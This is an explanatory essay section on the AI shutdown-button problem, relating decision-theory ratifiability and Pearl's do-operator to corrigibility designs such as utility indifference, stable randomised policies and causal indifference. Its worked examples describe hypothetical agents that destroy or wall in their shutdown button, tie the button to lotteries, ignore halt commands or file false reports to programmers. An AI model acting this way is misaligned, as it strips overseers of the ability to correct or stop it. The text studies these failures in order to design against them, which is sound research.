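Philosophers had studied a very similar test for decades before anyone applied it to shutdown buttons. Richard Jeffrey, a founder of evidential decision theory, called a decision ratifiable if the chosen act is best by the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that Paul Weirich and William Harper later defined ratifiability in terms of performing an act instead of deciding to perform it. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) gives a causal version, in which an act A is ratifiable if no alternative B has a higher expected utility on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably chosen A. The condition for a stable action has the same form, because the candidate action determines the probabilities used to compare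 it with the alternatives.

The best-known case without a ratifiable act is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A man learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he dies if he is in the city listed in Death's appointment book. The entry was written weeks ago from very reliable predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that the book is right nine times in ten. If the man decides on Aleppo, he should be 90 per cent confident that the book lists Aleppo, so he would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving there and a 90 per cent chance in Damascus. If he decides on Damascus, the chances are reversed.

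Joyce works through another case with numbers, adapted from the philosopher Andy Egan. You are considering whether to shoot a tyrant. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −10, and holding fire is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people like you have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70 per cent shoot, against 10 per cent of those without it. Shooting is therefore evidence that you have the lesion, and raises its probability to 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75. At that probability, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.75 = −5, so you should hold fire. But if you hold fire, the probability of a lesion is 0.125 and shooting would be worth 7.5, so neither act is ratifiable.

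A search for a ratifiable act sometimes settles on one option instead of cycling. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a choice between three boxes that a reliable predictor has filled. The transparent box always holds £100, but the contents of the red and green boxes depend on the prediction. If the predictor expected you to take the red box, it holds £120 and the green one £130. If she expected green, the red box holds £90 and the green one £70. If she expected transparent, they hold £100 each. Someone inclined towards red should switch to green, and then from green to transparent, where every box holds £100 and there is nothing to gain by moving. Yet a person who took the red box would probably have left with £120, so a ratifiable option, like a stable one, may not give the best result.

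Some philosophers think an agent caught in such a cycle can still reach a rational decision. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, follows the man in Damascus as he deliberates. Whenever Aleppo looks better, he becomes more confident that he will go there, and so more confident that Death will too, which makes Damascus look better. If these swings shrink, he ends up thinking each city is equally likely to be in the book, so neither looks better and he can pick either one. Joyce reaches a similar result for the shooter. On his view, you should act on your current estimate of an act's value only once it takes account of everything relevant, including what you are now likely to do. For the shooter, this happens when the probability of a lesion is 0.5. Both acts are then worth 0, so either is permissible.

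Philosophers still disagree about whether deliberation should settle on an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood think it should, and lists decisions with no ratifiable act, or with several, as an open problem. Brian Skyrms's models of deliberation always contain either a ratifiable option or a stable state of indecision. Schwarz objects that this result assumes the value of being undecided is a weighted average of the options' values, which isn't always true.

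The solution also doesn't carry over directly to the button. At q = 0.5, the two commitments about the asteroid tie at 0.5 each, but picking one moves the probability of a press to 0.99 or 0.01, which breaks the tie. The man in Damascus can pick a city without changing what is in the book, whereas the agent would have to randomise between its commitments to keep q at 0.5.

According to the encyclopedia, Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose measuring how far each act falls short of being ratifiable. With two options, an act's score is its value minus the alternative's, both calculated on the supposition that the agent performs the act. If we extend this to the asteroid example by comparing each action with its highest-valued alternative, leaving the button alone scores 0.01 − 0.90 = −0.89, and both commitments score 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98. The agent would then leave the button alone, as its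 designers would want. But if U_S ignores the asteroid, pressing only if it strikes has a positive score, and the agent goes back to using the outcome pump.

The deeper difference is that the agent's choice causes or prevents a press, whereas the man's choice is evidence about the appointment book but has no effect on it. He is therefore right to hold the entry fixed while he compares the two cities. When the agent holds q fixed, it ignores an effect it knows it has, because its designers want it to have no interest in that effect. The usual defence of ratifiability in causal decision theory is that agents shouldn't credit themselves with influence they lack. This doesn't support fixing q, but it does count against the rest of the formula. By conditioning on a press or its absence, the agent credits itself with influence over whether an asteroid hits the Earth, which it can't affect.

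## Replacing conditioning with Pearl's do-operator

The outcome pump works because the agent considers only the cases where the button happens to stay up. The agent could instead suppose that something outside the situation holds the button up, regardless of chance, and work out what would follow. Soares and colleagues left this kind of counterfactual reasoning to future work, and according to Arbital, Olah and Taylor's actual proposal takes this form. It uses the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to separate the effects of changing something from what one learns by observing it.

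### Seeing and doing

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, lists absurd results of choosing actions by conditional probability. Patients would avoid the doctor to reduce the probability that they were seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to reduce the chance of storms. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle back up doesn't affect the weather. An agent makes the same mistake if it builds an arm to press its button when a coin lands tails, as if the button could affect the coin.

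Probabilities alone can't show which way an influence runs. Pearl (2019), in *Section in Stuart Russell's Chapter 13 Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives the example of fire and smoke. Their joint probability equals both P(fire) · P(smoke | fire) and P(smoke) · P(fire | smoke). But putting out the fire stops the smoke, while clearing the smoke doesn't stop the fire. A causal graph represents this direction with an arrow from fire to smoke, because the mechanism that determines whether there is smoke responds to whether there is a fire.

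Pearl's main example has five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the ground is wet, and wet ground may be slippery. The joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable, conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

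Now suppose somebody turns the sprinkler on by hand. The sprinkler no longer responds to the season, so Pearl removes the factor P(sprinkler | season) and sets the sprinkler to "on" everywhere else:

P(season, rain, wet, slippery | do(sprinkler on)) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler on) · P(slippery | wet)

Applying the do-operator to the sprinkler cuts the arrow from the season to the sprinkler and leaves the other arrows in the graph in place. Only the variables downstream of the sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness, can change. For any variable, the operator removes that variable's own factor from the joint distribution, keeps all the others, and gives zero probability to every combination in which the variable has a value other than the one it was set to.

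To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the season is equally likely to be dry or wet. The probability of rain is 0.1 in the dry season and 0.6 in the wet one, and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.8 in the dry season and 0.2 in the wet one. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should conclude that the season is dry with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so the probability of rain is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. If they turn the sprinkler on themselves, they learn nothing about the season, so the probability of rain stays at 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

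The expression P(rain | do(sprinkler on)) gives the probability of rain under a new distribution, the one that results from the surgery. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, warns that it isn't a conditional probability, though it looks like one. Following the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, he explains that do(sprinkler on) is not an event in the original model, so one can't condition on it. This matters for the shutdown button because do(press) has no probability to use as the weight on U_S. The weight has to come from the ordinary probability of a press.

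### The coin and the arm

In the coin example, the button has two direct causes: the coin and whatever the agent has built. Once the agent has built the arm, the joint probability is

P(coin, button | arm) = P(coin) · P(button | coin, arm)

The arm presses the button on tails and never on heads. The second factor is therefore 1 for an unpressed button after heads and 0 for an unpressed button after tails, so P(heads | no press, arm) = 1. Setting the button to "unpressed" removes this factor and leaves only the coin's own probability:

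P(heads | do(no press), arm) = 0.5

With heads worth 10 and tails worth 0, the do-operator lowers the arm's value from 10 to 5, which is what the agent gets by just watching the coin. The agent therefore won't build the arm if building it reduces utility at all. An arm that presses the button on heads scored 0 under conditioning, which gave the agent a reason to remove it, but now also scores 5. The value of Fallenstein's lottery ticket falls from 999,999 to −0.9, even if the agent commits to pressing the button whenever the ticket loses.

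Standard causal decision theory would not have been enough to get this result. It applies the do-operator to the agent's own action, as Pearl does when he scores each option by the outcomes expected from carrying it out. Building the arm is already such an intervention, and the agent knows that the arm doesn't affect the coin. The agent goes wrong afterwards, when it conditions on the button not being pressed. The designers have to apply the do-operator to the button as well, although nobody is actually setting it from outside.

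Another possible repair is to keep conditioning but also hold the coin fixed. Vassend describes how sophisticated forms of evidential decision theory imitate causal reasoning in roughly this way. In his example, a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get more cancer overall, but among people with the gene, smokers and nonsmokers get cancer at the same rate. In the button case, the agent would calculate the value of an unpressed button separately for heads and tails, then weight each by 0.5. But once the arm is in place, the button is always pressed when the coin lands tails, so the agent has no cases of tails with an unpressed button to condition on. It needs a model of the mechanisms to work out what would happen if the coin landed tails and the button stayed up anyway.

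The do-operator also doesn't fix the correction term's other failure. If the corrected agent scores actions by E[U_N | do(no press)] instead of E[U_N | no press], it stops managing the news. But the score still omits U_S, so the agent would still program its heavy machinery to ignore the command to halt. Olah and Taylor's rule includes both U_N and U_S.

### The revised stability test

Under the revised rule, a candidate action a0 is stable if it maximises, over all available actions a, the score

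V(a; a0) = P(no press | a0) · E[U_N | a, do(no press)] + P(press | a0) · E[U_S | a, do(press)]

The weights are the same as before, and only the two expectations have changed. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* generalises the rule to any variable whose influence the agent should ignore. Its first example is an agent that maximises a reward signal. The agent should ignore any effect it has on the source code of the program that calculates the reward, so that it gains nothing by rewriting that program.

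We can understand the formula by imagining two runs of the world. In the first, the agent takes the candidate action a0, and we note whether anyone presses the button. In the second, the agent takes the alternative action a, and we set the button to the state we noted in the first. We then score the second run by U_N if the button is unpressed and by U_S if it is pressed. The average score over many such pairs is V(a; a0).

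The second run has its own coin flip. If an arm pressed the button in the first run because the coin landed tails, the coin in the second run still has an even chance of landing heads. The agent therefore can't improve its odds by choosing when the button gets pressed.

The agent must still account for what happens after a press, because do(press) cuts only the arrows that lead into the button. In the second run, the agent sees the pressed button and responds to it, and so do any machines it has built. The agent therefore prefers machinery that halts on command whenever q is above 1/1,001. Conditioning gives the same result here because nothing outside the agent's control influences both the button and the outcome.

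### The asteroid again

In the asteroid example, where a miss is worth 1 under both utilities, setting the button from outside doesn't affect the 0.01 chance of a miss. The two expectations are therefore 0.01 for every action, and every action scores

(1 − q) × 0.01 + q × 0.01 = 0.01

The cycle between the two commitments is gone, but all three actions are now stable. Because they tie, the agent has no reason to avoid taking control of the button. A small loss of utility is enough to break the tie. Suppose that building a device to carry out either commitment lowers both utilities by 0.001.

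| Action | Press probability it produces | Score with conditioning | Score with the do-operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Press only if it strikes | 0.99 | 0.999 − q | 0.009 |
| Press only if it misses | 0.01 | q − 0.001 | 0.009 |

With the do-operator, leaving the button alone is the best action at every q, including the q of 0.10 that it produces. It is therefore the only stable action.

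The repair also works when U_S ignores the asteroid. With conditioning, pressing the button only if the asteroid strikes was stable in this case. With the do-operator, leaving the button alone scores 0.01(1 − q) and either commitment scores 0.001 less, so leaving the button alone is again the only stable action.

The agent still has a reason to use any real influence it has over the asteroid. Suppose it could launch a probe that raises the chance of a miss from 0.01 to 0.05 but lowers both utilities by 0.002. The probe affects the asteroid without going through the button, so the surgery preserves this effect. If U_S values a miss as much as U_N does, the probe scores 0.048 at every q, and the agent launches it.

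These results rely on the agent ignoring a real correlation. That is harmless when the correlation is with a coin or an asteroid, but a button press is normally also evidence about what the programmers have noticed, and the do-operator discards that evidence too.

### Button states that an action rules out

The do-operator also avoids a problem with zero-probability events, which would matter even if no agent ever tied its button to bad luck. Like the correction term, the conditional stability test breaks down when it conditions on an event with zero probability. This can easily happen, since the test scores each alternative at the candidate's press probability.

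For example, suppose an agent can do its normal work, worth 100 under U_N, with a 0.3 chance of a press, or spend 5 units on walling in the button so that nobody can press it. Shutting down after a press is worth 50 either way. To check whether normal work is stable, the designers have to score the wall at q = 0.3, which requires E[U_S | wall, press]. But a press has probability zero once the button is walled in, so this conditional expectation is undefined and the designers can't complete the test.

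*Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) defines the effect of setting a variable to any value it can take. The intervention replaces the mechanism that normally determines the variable, so it doesn't matter whether that mechanism could have produced the chosen value. Building the wall therefore scores 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 50 = 81.5, against 85 for normal work, and the agent leaves the button accessible. A plainly joined agent would build the wall, scoring it at 95 because the button would certainly not be pressed.

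In the four-action shutdown game in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, each action determines with certainty whether the button is pressed, so conditioning would leave four of the eight expectations undefined. Intervening avoids this problem. Carey and Everitt find the same advantage in a design that intervenes on a human's instruction to continue or shut down, where their result doesn't require every instruction to have some chance of occurring.

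Replacing conditioning with the do-operator makes the agent rely more on its causal model. If the model is wrong about what pressing a walled-in button would do, the agent won't find out by observing a press.

### Actions that still undermine themselves

In the stability test, an agent's action affects both the expected utility in each branch and the probability of a press, which sets the weights. The do-operator changes only the expected utilities, so the weights still depend on how people respond to what the agent does.

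In the earlier example of an agent that can work or stop, no outside event affects both the button and the outcome, so the do-operator gives the same expectations as conditioning. At the press probability each action produces, the other action still scores higher, by 9 to 1, so neither is stable. The four-action game has the same problem, which Taylor avoids by letting the agent randomise.

The do-operator makes this problem less common. In the asteroid example, conditioning made each commitment look best over part of the range of q. With the do-operator, the same action is best for every q, so it is stable. The problem remains in cases like working or stopping, where U_N and U_S really favour different actions and the programmers' response keeps favouring the action the agent didn't take.

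### Constant weights

The designers could avoid the search for a fixed point by choosing q in advance and leaving it alone. The agent would then maximise

(1 − q) · E[U_N | a, do(no press)] + q · E[U_S | a, do(press)]

where q is a constant, such as 1/2. This is the earlier fixed-weight proposal with the do-operator in place of conditioning. Each action has only one score, so at least one action on a finite list must come first. The lottery ticket that used to be worth 750 to a fixed-weight agent with a suitable commitment is now worth 0.00075 with or without it.

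*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* shows that an ordinary utility function can produce nearly the same behaviour using a three-sided die. The die lands on *a* or *b*, each with a very small probability ε, and otherwise on its blank side. If it lands on *a*, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down. If it lands on *b*, a hidden mechanism pushes the button down. If it lands on blank, the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die.

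With q as the weight on U_S, the agent's utility is (1 − q) · U_N if the die lands on *a*, q · U_S if it lands on *b*, and zero if it is blank. Its expected utility is then approximately

ε · {(1 − q) · E[U_N | do(no press)] + q · E[U_S | do(press)]}

The factor ε multiplies every action's score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The die can stand in for the do-operator because it is independent of everything else. If it lands on *a*, the button stays up for a reason unrelated to the coin, so heads still has a probability of 0.5 even if the agent has built an arm.

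With q set to 1/2, the agent pursues the average of U_N and U_S until the moment somebody could press the button. It then looks at the button and pursues whichever utility applies. Before that moment, it tries to acquire resources and delay important decisions, since it will soon know which goal to pursue. It has no reason to cause or prevent a press, because trying to do so makes no difference in the only cases that count towards its utility. But those cases are extremely rare, and according to the post, the agent's disregard for all the others has serious side effects.

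Carey and Everitt study a closely related design, which they call causal indifference. They add the two branches without weights, which ranks actions the same way as setting q to 1/2. Their U_S subtracts a penalty, k, if the agent fails to shut down. In the heavy machinery example with k = 1,000, software that halts on command would score 99 + 0 = 99, and software that ignores the command would score 100 − 1,000 = −900.

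The paper proves that, under certain conditions, some value of k gives an agent that properly follows shutdown instructions. The proof for the correction term had to assume that the first actions that are best for U_N leave the agent able to obey. Causal indifference requires only that some first action does, a much weaker condition that the heavy machinery example meets. But the result also assumes that indifference keeps the human vigilant, and the paper includes an example where the method fails.

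With constant weights, the agent also ignores the true probability of a press. If q is fixed at 1/2, the safeguard that lowers U_N by 10 and raises U_S by 40 after a press is worth −5 + 20 = 15, so the agent always installs it, even though it is worth having only if the probability of a press is above 0.2. The do-operator doesn't fix this, because the error is in the weights, not the expectations.

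*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* treats Olah and Taylor's rule as the version in which q equals the actual probability of a press. Under that rule, the agent values the safeguard correctly, but the designers again need a stable action, and the agent that can only work or stop doesn't have one.

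## Finding a randomised policy when no single action is stable

The agent that can only work or stop does have a stable policy if it can toss a coin. Working is worth 10 under U_N and leads to a press nine times in ten. Stopping is worth 10 under U_S and leads to a press one time in ten. If the agent chooses between them with equal chances, the probability of a press, q, is 0.5. Working and stopping then both score 5, so the agent can't do better by always choosing one of them.

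Olah and Taylor meant their rule for randomised policies from the start. Some online copies of *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* have lost its central formula. Written for a shutdown button, it is

V(d′; d) = (1 − q(d)) · E[U_N | d′, do(no press)] + q(d) · E[U_S | d′, do(press)]

Here d and d′ are probability distributions over actions, and q(d) is the probability that the button is pressed when the agent draws its action from d. The distribution d is stable if no d′ scores higher than d when the weights are computed from d. Even when d′ equals d, the two actions can differ, because the agent draws them separately. It may draw "work" in the run that determines whether the button is pressed and "stop" in the run that is scored.

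The score of a mix is the average of its actions' scores, so testing a mix is no harder than testing a single action. To test a mix d, we compute q(d), score every action at that q, and check that each action the mix uses has the highest score.

### The four-action game

Taylor's post illustrates the rule with an agent that makes paperclips. The agent's utility is the number of clips if nobody presses the button, and depends on how promptly it shuts down if somebody does.

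| Action | Press probability it produces | U_N if unpressed | U_S if pressed | Score at weight q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10q |
| Press the button, then shut down | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5q |
| Make 10 paperclips | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10(1 − q) |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9(1 − q) |

Shutting down at once and destroying the button both give q = 0, and at q = 0 the best action is to make 10 clips. The other two actions give q = 1, and at q = 1 the best action is to shut down at once. So none of the four actions is stable.

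Making 10 clips and shutting down immediately score the same when 10(1 − q) = 10q, which gives q = 0.5. One always leads to a press and the other never does, so the agent must choose each half the time. At q = 0.5 they both score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5. According to the post, no other distribution is stable.

In one respect, this is what the designers wanted. Destroying the button isn't the best action at any q, because it gives up a clip to change a probability that the agent treats as fixed. For the same reason, pressing the button is worse than shutting down immediately.

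But the agent receives a utility of 0 whichever action it draws, although the policy scores 5 by its own rule. If it draws "shut down at once", nobody presses the button, so U_N applies, and there are no clips. If it draws "make 10 paperclips", somebody presses the button, so U_S applies, and making clips is worth 0. Destroying the button would have earned 9. The score of 5 comes entirely from pairs of draws that don't match, such as making 10 clips in a world where nobody pressed the button because the agent had shut down.

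The randomised policy is also stable only if the agent doesn't reconsider after the draw. Suppose it draws "shut down at once". It now knows that nobody will press the button, and at q = 0 making 10 clips scores 10 and shutting down scores 0. If it ran the test again now, it would change its mind, and the rule gives it no reason to stick to the draw.

A comment under the post gives a one-bit example of the gap between score and result. An agent outputs 0 or 1, and an opponent who sees the output copies it. The agent earns 1 if the two outputs differ, so it always earns 0. But if the agent ignores its influence over the opponent, the stable policy is to output each number half the time, which has a score of 0.5 even though the agent still earns 0.

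The gap can be arbitrarily large. A follow-up post, *games for factoring out variables*, gives an example with three actions: left, right and centre. The table below uses 1,000 for the post's adjustable number. Rows show the action being scored, and columns show the action that determines the variable the agent ignores.

| | Left | Right | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | −1,000 | 1,001 | 0 |
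| **Right** | 1,001 | −1,000 | 0 |
| **Centre** | 0 | 0 | −1 |

An equal mix of left and right scores 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,001 = 0.5, which beats the 0 for centre, so the mix is stable. But the agent takes only one action, and its real utility is the diagonal entry for that action, so it loses 1,000 whether it goes left or right. Centre would have lost it only 1. A commenter objected that two agents choosing at random would average 1/2 each, and the reply was that the second agent exists only in the calculation.

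### Why a stable mix always exists

Taylor's post uses a fixed-point theorem to guarantee a solution. By Brouwer's theorem, the basic version, every continuous function from a simplex (a line segment, triangle, tetrahedron or higher-dimensional equivalent) to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly here, because an agent's best reply can jump from one action to another when q changes slightly, and several actions can tie.

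Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the result to functions that assign a whole set of points to each point. Some point then belongs to its own set, provided that:

- every set is non-empty and closed, meaning that it includes its boundary;
- every set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members;
- the function is upper semi-continuous. If a sequence of points approaches x, and points chosen from their sets approach y, then y belongs to the set assigned to x.

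The randomised policies over a finite list of actions form a simplex. With two actions, it is the line from "always work" to "always stop", and with three, it is a triangle with one action at each corner. We assign each policy d the set of policies that score highest when the weights come from d. A policy is stable if it belongs to its own set.

The set is never empty, because one of finitely many actions must score highest. It is convex because the score under the do-operator is linear in the mixing weights. Setting the button from outside gives the agent no evidence about which action it drew, so each action keeps the probability that the policy gave it:

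E[U_N | d′, do(no press)] = Σ d′(a) · E[U_N | a, do(no press)]

The same holds for U_S after do(press). So if two policies tie for the top score, every mix of them ties too. Finally, the scores vary continuously with both d and d′, so if a sequence of policies and a sequence of best replies to them both converge, the limiting reply is a best reply to the limiting policy. This also makes each set of best replies closed.

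The coin toss at the start of this section shows how the sets help. Let x be the probability that the agent works, so that q = 0.1 + 0.8x. The best reply is to work if x is below 0.5 and to stop if it is above. An agent restricted to single actions therefore has no stable choice, because the best reply to always working is to stop and the best reply to always stopping is to work. At x = 0.5, every mix is a best reply, including x = 0.5 itself.

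A stable policy is also an equilibrium of a game. *Games for factoring out variables* splits the agent into two players. One picks the action that is scored, and the other picks the action that sets the button probability. The second player's payoff follows the same rule with the roles swapped. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the stable policies are exactly the equilibria in which both players use the same distribution. Any program that finds such equilibria will therefore find a stable policy.

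Taylor's post mentions an equivalent tool, a "finite reflective oracle". *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced such oracles for programs that have to predict one another. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above p?" and may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. In one example, a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above a half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly a half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. The agent that works or stops is in much the same position, because settling on either option makes the other better.

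Taylor expects that an exact solution will usually be hard to compute in practice, but she notes that the definition extends naturally to nearly optimal policies.

### Mixing under conditioning

If we use conditioning instead of the do-operator, there are two ways to score a mix, and they disagree in the asteroid example where a miss is worth 1 under both utilities. Suppose the first device presses the button only if the asteroid strikes, and the second presses it only if the asteroid misses.

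Suppose we score each action separately and then average the scores. The average score is also linear. If the agent uses the two devices equally often, q is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. Both devices then score 0.5, against 0.01 for leaving the button alone, so the mix is stable. Arbital suggests that this version of the rule may have no fixed point, which is true for single actions. Randomising produces a fixed point, but it is a mix of two outcome pumps. Its score is 0.5, while the real chance of a miss is still 0.01.

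The other way is to condition on the button for the mixture as a whole. An unpressed button is then evidence about which device the agent built, as well as about the asteroid. With an equal mix, the button stays unpressed with probability 0.5. This is the sum of a 0.005 probability that the agent built the first device and the asteroid missed, and a 0.495 probability that the agent built the second device and the asteroid struck. The probability of a miss given no press is 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01, and the probability given a press is also 0.01. The equal mix therefore scores 0.01, while either device on its own scores 0.5.

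Holding q at 0.5 and varying how often the agent builds the first device gives these scores:

| Share of first device | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.5 |

The score is convex along all three edges of the triangle of policies, so a mix of two corners scores below the weighted average of their scores. Two corners can tie for the best score while the mixes between them score lower. The set of best replies is then not convex, so Kakutani's theorem no longer applies.

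No policy is stable. As with single actions, every policy scores 0.01 at its own q. The first device scores 1 − q and the second scores q, so at least one of them always scores 0.5 or more, and the agent would rather switch to that device.

### Finding the mix with straight lines

If the button has two states, we can find every stable policy under the do-operator by drawing straight lines on a graph. This requires three numbers for each action: its U_N with the button held up, its U_S with the button held down, and the press probability it actually produces.

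1. Draw each action's score as a straight line, from its U_N at q = 0 to its U_S at q = 1.
2. Trace the highest line at each q. This upper envelope is a chain of straight segments that meet at kinks.
3. For each segment, check whether the press probability of the action on it lies within the segment's range of q. If so, the action is stable.
4. For each kink, check whether its q lies between the press probabilities of the two actions that meet there. If so, some mix of them is stable.

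At a kink with q = q*, where actions a and b meet, the mix uses action a with probability

(q* − p_b) / (p_a − p_b)

where p_a and p_b are the actions' press probabilities. If more than two lines pass through the kink, any mix of those actions that produces q* will do. The same goes for actions whose lines coincide along a segment: any mix of them is stable if the q it produces falls in that segment.

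In an invented example, the agent that can work or stop gets a third option, careful work. Careful work is worth 6 under either utility function and leads to a button press with probability 0.7.

| Action | Line | Highest for q between | Press probability | Stable alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 − 10q | 0 and 0.4 | 0.9 | No |
| Careful work | 6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.7 | No |
| Stop | 10q | 0.6 and 1 | 0.1 | No |

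The kink at 0.4 joins work and careful work, but no mix of the two is stable there because their press probabilities, 0.9 and 0.7, are both above 0.4. The kink at 0.6 joins careful work and stopping, and a mix of these is stable because 0.6 lies between their press probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1. The stable mix uses careful work with probability (0.6 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 5/6 and stops the rest of the time. If careful work had led to a press with probability 0.5, it would have been stable on its own.

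The procedure always finds a stable policy, and for a two-state button this can be proved without Kakutani's theorem. At the left end of the envelope q is 0, so it can't exceed the press probability of the action on top, and at the right end q is 1, so it can't be lower than that probability. Somewhere along the envelope, q must therefore reach or pass the press probability. If this happens along a segment, the action on top there is stable. If it happens at a kink, a mix of the two actions that meet there is stable.

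### Several stable policies

More than one policy can be stable. Suppose action A is worth 10 without a press and 0 after one, and leads to a press with probability 0.1. Action B is worth 0 without a press and 10 after one, and leads to a press with probability 0.9. These are the numbers for working and stopping with the press probabilities exchanged. A scores higher when q is below 0.5 and B scores higher when q is above 0.5, so both actions are stable, each with a score of 9. The two actions tie at q = 0.5, and an equal mix of them leads to a press with probability 0.5, so the mix is stable too, with a score of 5.

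The equal mix is fragile here. If the agent leans slightly towards A, q falls below 0.5, which makes A look even better. In the original example with working and stopping, leaning towards work raises q, which makes stopping look better, so the agent returns to the mix.

The agent needs a rule for choosing among the three. *games for factoring out variables* suggests taking the stable policy with the highest score. As with single actions, this brings back a preference over q, because the choice depends on which utility function happens to assign higher values. Suppose B is worth 12 after a press instead of 10. A still scores 9, B now scores 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and the agent picks the policy under which a press is nearly certain. If B were worth 8 after a press, it would score 7.2, and the agent would pick the policy under which a press is unlikely.

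The same post considers dropping the stability test and choosing the policy that scores highest at its own q. In the four-action game, destroying the button scores 9 on this measure and the stable mix scores 5, so the agent destroys the button.

We could also take the button probability from somewhere else, so that there is no fixed point to find and no choice among several. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes this. The designers specify a reference distribution over actions, the agent uses the press probability that this distribution would produce, and it then optimises freely. The comments raise three problems:

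- The reference distribution may have little to do with what the agent actually does. If it consists of random actions that nobody would bother to interrupt, the agent will be confident that the button is up and won't spend anything on looking at it.
- An agent that updates the probability as it acts may not be reflectively stable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it starts with a q of 0.1 and expects to revise this to 0.9 after it alarms the programmers. Its present calculation treats the button as independent of its actions, so the revision looks like a mistake, and it has reason to rewrite itself to keep 0.1.
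- The formula conditions on the state of the button, so the agent can still enter a lottery and arrange a press if it loses. Somebody pointed this out three years after the post appeared.

The do-operator would deal with the lottery but leaves the other two problems as they are.

### Ten steps instead of one

A real agent acts more than once and can watch the button while working. Taylor's post applies the rule to a ten-step game. On each step the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy the button, or shut down for good. A human presses the button once there are eight clips, unless the agent has destroyed it. U_N is the number of clips, and U_S is the number of steps the agent spends shut down.

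Taylor proposes a policy in which, half the time, the agent makes seven clips and shuts down, and the other half, it makes eight and shuts down. This gives a q of 0.5. On average the agent makes 7.5 clips and is off for 2.5 steps, so the policy scores 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 5. According to the post, this is the best score available at that q.

A commenter found a better response to Taylor's mix. The agent can make eight clips and then look at the button. If the button is down, it shuts down for the last two steps, and if not, it makes two more clips. This scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, so the mix isn't stable.

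The correct mix, worked out in a further comment, also follows from the envelope. Shutting down at once is worth 0 without a press and 10 with one, which gives the line 10q. Making clips until the button goes down is worth 10 without a press and 2 with one, which gives 10 − 8q. The lines cross at q = 5/9. The button is pressed exactly when the agent makes clips, so the agent makes clips with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9.

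This randomised policy scores 50/9, or about 5.6, but its real expected utility is only 10/9, or about 1.1. The agent either makes eight clips, provokes a button press and is off for two steps, which gives a utility of 2 under U_S, or shuts down at the start with no clips and no press, which gives 0. Making seven clips and then stopping would have a real utility of 7, but it fails the test because it produces q = 0, and at q = 0 making ten clips scores 10.

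Taylor also worried that some of the policies she took to be optimal in this game keep making clips after a press. She looked for another decision rule that would prevent this but found none that was reflectively stable. In the corrected solution, the agent does stop when it sees the press, because every further clip would lower U_S. A commenter also suggested defining the rule over whole policies, with distributions over single actions as a special case, but couldn't work out which policy this would select in the ten-step game.

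### Choosing from the Pareto frontier

A later proposal also uses randomised policies but searches for the right weights instead of a stable policy. It calculates two totals for each policy, the expected U_N counting only cases without a press and the expected U_S counting only cases with one. It keeps the policies on the Pareto frontier, where no change can raise one total without lowering the other. Mixing policies makes this frontier continuous.

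Each policy on the frontier is best for some pair of weights on the two totals. With all the weight on U_N, the agent will try to keep the button from being pressed, and with all the weight on U_S, it will try to get it pressed. The argument is that under some policy between these extremes, the agent gains nothing from a small change in the probability of a press, and that the agent should use this policy.

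The false report to the programmers illustrates this in a simple case. Honest work is worth 100 without a press, and shutting down is worth 50 after one. Weights of 1/3 on U_N and 2/3 on U_S make the two cases worth the same, about 33.3 each. Honest work then scores 1/3 × 0.7 × 100 + 2/3 × 0.3 × 50 = 33.3, and the false report scores 1/3 × 0.9 × 95 + 2/3 × 0.1 × 50 = 31.8, so the agent stays honest. The weights serve the same purpose as the constant c_high in plain joining, but the agent finds them by searching, so the programmers don't have to guess them in advance.

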